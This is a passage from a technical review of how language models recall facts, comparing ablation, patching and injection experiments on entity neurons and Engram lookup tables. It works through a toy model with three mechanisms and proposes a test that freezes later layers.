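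With its tables switched off, the larger model kept 29% to 44% of its scores on factual tests, compared with 81% to 93% on reading comprehension. The researchers warn that this drop may overstate what the tables contribute, because the model never trained without them. The ordinary model scored 19.2% on PopQA, close to the Engram model's 19.4%. Training seems to have moved many facts into the tables without adding many new ones of the kind PopQA tests.

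DeepSeek has since built Engram into a much larger model. According to its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the tables hold 196 billion parameters and again feed into the second and fifteenth layers. In *Let the Gate Decide*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) set every row of these tables to zero, and the model's PopQA score fell from 52.39% to 15.63%. The same test on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has a similar table only in its second layer, lowered the score from 39.55% to 26.65%, so about a third of that model's correct answers depended on a single early lookup.

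The tables matter most for rare names. In "Who is the author of The Pianoplayers?", the gate was 0.035 at "The" and between 0.20 and 0.26 at the three tokens of "Pianoplayers". When Chen, Li and colleagues stored the rows at very low precision, accuracy fell by 6.24 points for the least popular quarter of subjects and by 1.51 for the most popular. Entity cells would instead matter most for famous names, which may be the only names that have them. DeepSeek's tables, with 768 million rows, have room for far more names.

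Two editing experiments gave different results on how directly a row in an early table controls the answer. *EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) changed only the rows that the model fetches at the last token of the subject. On CounterFact, 99.5% of these edits succeeded on the original prompt and 97.0% on new wordings. In *User as Engram* (2026), a small model recalled facts written into its early table only about a quarter of the time, but it always recalled those written into its late table. The paper attributes the lower recall to the layers above the early table, which rework what that table adds.

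The two methods probably differ in how they choose the new content. Cai and colleagues ran each candidate vector through the rest of the model and adjusted it until the model gave the new answer, so their method accounted for later processing. As with ROME, their success doesn't prove that the original fact was in those rows. Still, the low recall in the other experiment suggests that later layers transform what an early lookup provides, even in a model that does that lookup in one step.

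## What the experiments measure and how to separate the accounts

Even a model with a built-in lookup table needs later layers to turn the row it fetches into an answer. A neuron in an ordinary transformer may also need later layers to turn its output into an answer, but most experiments on factual recall can't show whether it does. These experiments differ in what they change, where they change it and how they measure the result.

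| Experiment | Unit | Token position | Intervention | Outcome measure | What a positive result rules out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | A few neurons | The blank | Zeroing or doubling | Probability of the answer | The neurons have no influence on the answer |
| Meng and colleagues | Ten MLP layers | Last subject token | Restoring outputs in a noisy run | Probability of the answer | The outputs contain nothing that helps recover the answer |
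| Geva and colleagues | Ten MLP or attention layers | Last subject token | Zeroing | Attributes rate | Related words reach the vector just as well without the block |
| Choe and colleagues | Five MLP or attention layers | Last subject token | Zeroing | Attributes rate, including near-synonyms | The same |
| Google DeepMind | One neuron at a time | Last token of the name | Mean ablation | Log probability of nine facts | The same neurons matter equally for every fact |
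| Yona and colleagues, suppression | One neuron | All positions | Multiplying by factors down to −3 | Rescaled log probability | The neuron's output can't disturb recall |
| Yona and colleagues, injection | One neuron | Placeholder | Setting the activation | Right first token among the top five | The relation and an average entity are enough to explain the answer |
| Hochman and colleagues | Whole layers | All subject tokens | Substituting another subject's vectors | Top answer | The path would still work with a layer missing |

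The single-neuron tests let activations in later layers change in response, and the layer tests can't show how many neurons in a layer matter. A model in which one early neuron identifies Merkel and later layers supply her attributes could therefore give a positive result in most of these rows.

### Three mechanisms, not two

A toy model shows the problem. Suppose a model answers "German" when the score for that word reaches 3. Let n be 1 if a supposed Merkel neuron is active and 0 if not, and let s be 1 if the prompt contains her name and 0 if not. Three mechanisms all give a score of 4 in a normal run:

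- **Direct lookup:** the neuron writes the whole answer, so the score is 4n.
- **Trigger:** the neuron only marks the vector as Merkel's, and five later layers each add 0.8 when they detect the mark. The score is 5 × 0.8n.
- **Gradual enrichment:** the neuron adds 0.8, and four later layers each add 0.8 in response to the name itself. The score is 0.8n + 4 × 0.8s.

| Test | Direct lookup | Trigger | Gradual enrichment |
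|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Neuron removed | 0 | 0 | 3.2 |
| Neuron injected without the name | 4 | 4 | 0.8 |
| Neuron injected, later layers held at their values without the injection | 4 | 0 | 0.8 |

In the trigger account, a few neurons recognize the entity and later layers gradually build up its attributes. A trigger gives the same scores as a direct lookup in the first three tests, so repeating those tests on more entities would not distinguish the two. Only the last test can, because it prevents the later layers from responding to the neuron, and the model then produces the answer only if the neuron is a lookup.

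In the toy model, deleting the later layers from a normal run would produce the same scores of 4, 0 and 0.8. In a real model, however, those layers also compute things unrelated to Merkel, and deleting them could prevent the model from answering at all. Holding them at the values they have without the injection preserves those other computations and removes only the layers' response to the neuron.

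The toy model is simpler than a real one because its contributions just add up. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, proved that removing a component from an intact run and restoring it in a corrupted run generally measure different effects. The difference between the effects is an interaction between the component and the rest of the model:

interaction = S(intact) − S(removed) − S(restored alone) + S(neither)

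Here S is the score, and S(neither), the score with neither the name nor the neuron, is 0 in the toy model. The interaction is zero for all three mechanisms. For gradual enrichment, it is 4 − 3.2 − 0.8 + 0 = 0. If a second neuron could also set off the trigger, removing the first would leave the score at 4, injecting the first alone would also give 4, and the interaction would be 4 − 4 − 4 + 0 = −4. If the trigger needed both neurons, removing the first or injecting it alone would give 0, and the interaction would be +4.

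Interactions in real models can be proportionally this large. In GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that restoring one attention head that copies names raised the right name's lead over the wrong one by 2.575, but removing it lowered the lead by only 0.294. The head ranked first of 144 by the effect of restoring it, but 12th by the effect of removing it. These measurements cover attention heads, not MLP neurons, but they are a reason to run both tests on any supposed entity cell.

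### How accuracy can hide a loss

Under gradual enrichment, removing the neuron leaves a score of 3.2, so the model still answers "German". A researcher who counts right answers would see no effect at all. Suppose the only rival is "English", with a constant score of 3. The probability of "German" is then

P = 1 / (1 + e^(3 − S))

The probability of the correct answer falls from 73% to 55% when its score falls from 4 to 3.2, and the log probability falls from −0.31 to −0.60. If the researcher also removes a later layer, the score drops to 2.4 and the answer changes to "English". A researcher who measured only accuracy would then attribute the whole loss to the later layer, although each removal lowered the score by 0.8.

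For this reason, Google DeepMind considered the loss more reliable than accuracy when many components contribute to one output. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) makes a similar point about models with near-perfect accuracy, where an ablation can lower confidence without changing the answer. The paths that Hochman and colleagues found and the injection successes of Yona and colleagues both depend on thresholds. Under the top-five rule, an injection that moves the right answer from 5,000th place to sixth counts as a failure, while one that moves it from sixth to fifth counts as a success.

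Plain probability has a different weakness, which is that it can't fall below zero. Zhang and Nanda studied a head in GPT-2 small that makes the right name less likely. In their corrupted runs, that name had an average probability of only 0.03, so restoring the head could lower it by at most 0.03. The measured effect was −0.022, too small to stand out from the other heads. The head did stand out when they measured the logit difference, which is the right answer's score minus a wrong answer's score.

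The logit difference also removes effects that the two answers share. If an injected neuron raised the scores of "German" and "English" by 2 each, the probability of "German" could rise, but the difference between the two scores would stay the same. However, the logit difference depends on which wrong answer the researcher chooses, so log probability is a useful second measure.

The choice even affects which tokens seem important. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the subject with a similar one in GPT-2 XL, the total effect of restoring MLPs at the last subject token was 4.33 times the effect at the middle subject tokens when measured by probability, but 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. When they used noise instead of a similar subject, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the middle tokens had the larger effect by logit difference. Later work therefore focuses on the last subject token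 partly because effects were measured by probability.

### What replaces the activation

An ablation replaces an activation with another value, and the choice of value affects the result. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) treats a component's output as the sum of its average and its variation around that average. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the variation.

The difference between zero ablation and mean ablation matters most for components that are usually active. For the baseball neuron in Pythia 2.8B, zero ablation increased the loss on baseball players more than three times as much as mean ablation did. But mean ablation isn't always better. In preliminary tests for *Thinking Sparks!*, it often failed to distinguish important groups of attention heads from unimportant ones.

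Researchers can also use the component's value from another prompt, which is called resample ablation. Ahmad and colleagues put all these interventions on one scale. If a is the activation in the original prompt and a′ the activation in the comparison prompt, then replacing a with v gives a dose

λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a), with m = (a + a′) / 2

A dose of 1 leaves the activation unchanged, 0 puts it halfway between the two prompts, and −1 gives it the value from the comparison prompt. Suppose the Obama neuron in Qwen2.5-7B has an activation of 4.5 for Obama, 0.3 for Trump and 0.5 on average:

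| Intervention | New activation | Dose |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5 | 1 |
| Mean ablation | 0.5 | −0.9 |
| Replacement with Trump's value | 0.3 | −1 |
| Zero ablation | 0 | −1.1 |
| Multiplication by −3 | −13.5 | −7.6 |

The three milder ablations are nearly equivalent because the neuron in this example is almost inactive for other people, as a true entity cell should be. If recall of facts about Obama depends on such a neuron, any of the three should impair it. A factor of −3 is a much larger intervention. In Ahmad and colleagues' experiments, later components responded almost linearly between doses of 1 and −1, but the response levelled off beyond −1. A result at −7.6 therefore can't be scaled back to estimate the effect of simply removing the neuron. Yona and colleagues tested 20 factors between 1 and −3, so their curve passes close to zero ablation. The value there would better measure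 whether the neuron is necessary than the value at −3.

The kind of ablation doesn't always change the conclusion. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* compared mean and zero ablation on groups of neurons in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, each linked to one domain of tasks. For one group, mean ablation lowered accuracy in its own domain by 6.2 percentage points and zero ablation by 8.5. Both lowered accuracy in other domains by less than one point, so the effect was about equally selective with either method. These groups were large, however, and results for a single neuron may depend more on the method.

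### Activations far outside the normal range

Injection can mislead in a similar way. Suppose the neuron in the trigger model also adds 0.02 directly to the score for "German", too little to make a practical difference at its normal activation. At 200 times that activation, it adds 4, enough to produce the answer even with every later layer frozen. A trigger would then look like a direct lookup. Yona and colleagues tried strengths up to 200, so a freezing test should use a strength of 1, the neuron's activation when the model reads the real name.

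An intervention can work through the wrong mechanism even when the altered vector looks normal. Liu and Chen tested this with hidden pathways planted in four models. They tried to identify which successful interventions on a pronoun task relied on these pathways by measuring the distance from the altered vector to the nearest natural one. This did worse than chance in every model (ROC AUC between 0.21 and 0.46), because interventions that relied on the hidden pathways tended to produce vectors closer to natural ones than the other interventions did.

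Their other method, which limits later neurons to their normal ranges, worked better, and ordinary patching in the unmodified Qwen2.5-7B passed that check. But they also used an optimizer to find a direction that changed the answer, after excluding the directions that normally carry the information. At the last token, about 30% of its successes on subject–verb agreement depended on later neurons outside their usual ranges. Choosing the best of nine injection strengths is much milder optimization, but these results show why a strength should not be chosen by its success alone.

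### How entities and layer windows bias results

Most of these experiments include only facts the model already recalls correctly, which is reasonable for studying successful recall but favours well-known entities. Hochman and colleagues also required one-token answers, and Yona and colleagues injected only neurons that had passed the ablation filter, so neither result applies directly to entities in general.

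Tuning on the test questions adds a further bias. If an intervention had a 5% chance of succeeding by luck at each of nine strengths, and the strengths were independent, it would have a 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37%, chance of succeeding at least once. The strengths aren't independent, so the true figure would be lower, but the remedy is still to choose the neuron and strength on some questions and test them on others. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* did this for attention heads in a copying task. It also compared the five highest-scoring heads with 1,000 random draws of matched heads, and the selected heads' effect on the held-out data clearly exceeded that of the controls.

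Wide windows of layers create two opposite errors. Small contributions from many layers can look like one strong site. In the toy model, removing a window that covers the neuron's layer and all later layers reduces the score to 0 in all three cases, because that window contains the whole mechanism. A single decisive layer can also look like gradual enrichment, because it affects every window that includes it. When a ten-layer window moves up the network one layer at a time, that layer produces a plateau ten windows wide.

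Zhang and Nanda recommend testing single layers first and using windows of several layers only when single layers have little effect. Removing more components doesn't always have a larger effect. In GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating the 26 heads known to matter for a name-copying task lowered the right name's lead over the wrong one by about 4.8, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. With only the 26 ablated, the remaining heads favoured the wrong name.

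### A test that combines injection and freezing

A literature search in early December 2026 found no published experiment that injects a single entity neuron while freezing the later layers, so the following test is a proposal. Qwen2.5-7B is the natural model to start with because its entity cells have the clearest effects.

1. Choose entities from very famous to obscure, with at least ten known facts for each. Use some of the facts to select the neuron and the rest for the test.
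2. Run a prompt such as "Fact: the mother tongue of X:", with the vector at X set to an average entity in the neuron's layer. Save the attention and MLP outputs at X in every later layer.
3. Repeat the run with the neuron set to its normal activation for Merkel, and let the later layers respond.
4. Repeat the injection, but put the saved outputs back at X in every later layer. The words after X can still read the vector there.

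In each run, the score S is the logit difference between the right answer and a fixed wrong answer of the same type. The share of the effect that survives freezing is

share = (S(frozen) − S(average entity)) / (S(injected) − S(average entity))

The share is near 1 for a direct lookup and near 0 for a trigger. It is also near 1 for gradual enrichment in the toy model, because the neuron adds the same 0.8 whether or not the other layers are frozen. The share is therefore meaningful only alongside the size of the injection effect. A real neuron could fall in between. A neuron with a large injection effect and a share of 0.3 would supply about a third of the answer itself and cause later layers to supply the rest.

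The table gives the predictions for the main test and its controls.

| Run | Direct lookup | Trigger | Gradual enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name present, neuron given another person's value | Answer lost | Answer lost | Small fall in log probability |
| Neuron injected | Answer appears | Answer appears | Small rise |
| Neuron injected, later layers frozen at X | Answer appears | No effect | The same small rise |
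| Another person's neuron injected | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Merkel's whole vector from the neuron's layer, later layers frozen at X | Answer appears | No effect | Partial effect |
| Merkel's whole vector from a much later layer, layers above frozen at X | Answer appears | Answer appears | Answer appears |

The last run checks the method. Merkel's vector should need no further processing by that layer, and the lock operation can confirm this. If the answer still doesn't appear, freezing has disrupted the model in some other way, and a failure in the main test would be weak evidence about the neuron. Random neurons from the same layer, matched for activation and the length of their output vectors, would be another control. The researchers should also repeat the successful runs with later neurons limited to their normal ranges, as Liu and Chen did.

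If the neuron is a trigger, unfreezing the later layers one at a time would show which of them respond to it. In the toy model, each of the five layers would add 0.8 to the score, raising it from 0 to 4, but accuracy would jump suddenly at the fourth layer.

Even with the layers at X frozen, later positions can still add facts. For example, MLPs at the last position might receive only Merkel's identity and retrieve "German" there. A second version of the test should therefore also freeze the MLPs at the positions after X. If the model still gives the answer under the first freeze but not the second, the neuron probably triggers retrieval at the end of the prompt. This inference holds only if the whole vector from a much later layer still produces the answer under the second freeze. Attention heads that store links between subjects and answers in their own weights are harder to rule out, because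 freezing them would also block the route from X to the prediction.

The closest precedent is the second tracing experiment by Meng and colleagues. Restoring the subject's whole vector in the lowest layers lost its effect once they froze the later MLPs. Since the vector includes the output of every earlier neuron at that position, this is evidence against a direct lookup in the lowest layers of GPT-2 XL. But the experiment can't distinguish a trigger from gradual enrichment, because it restored the whole vector rather than a single neuron's output.
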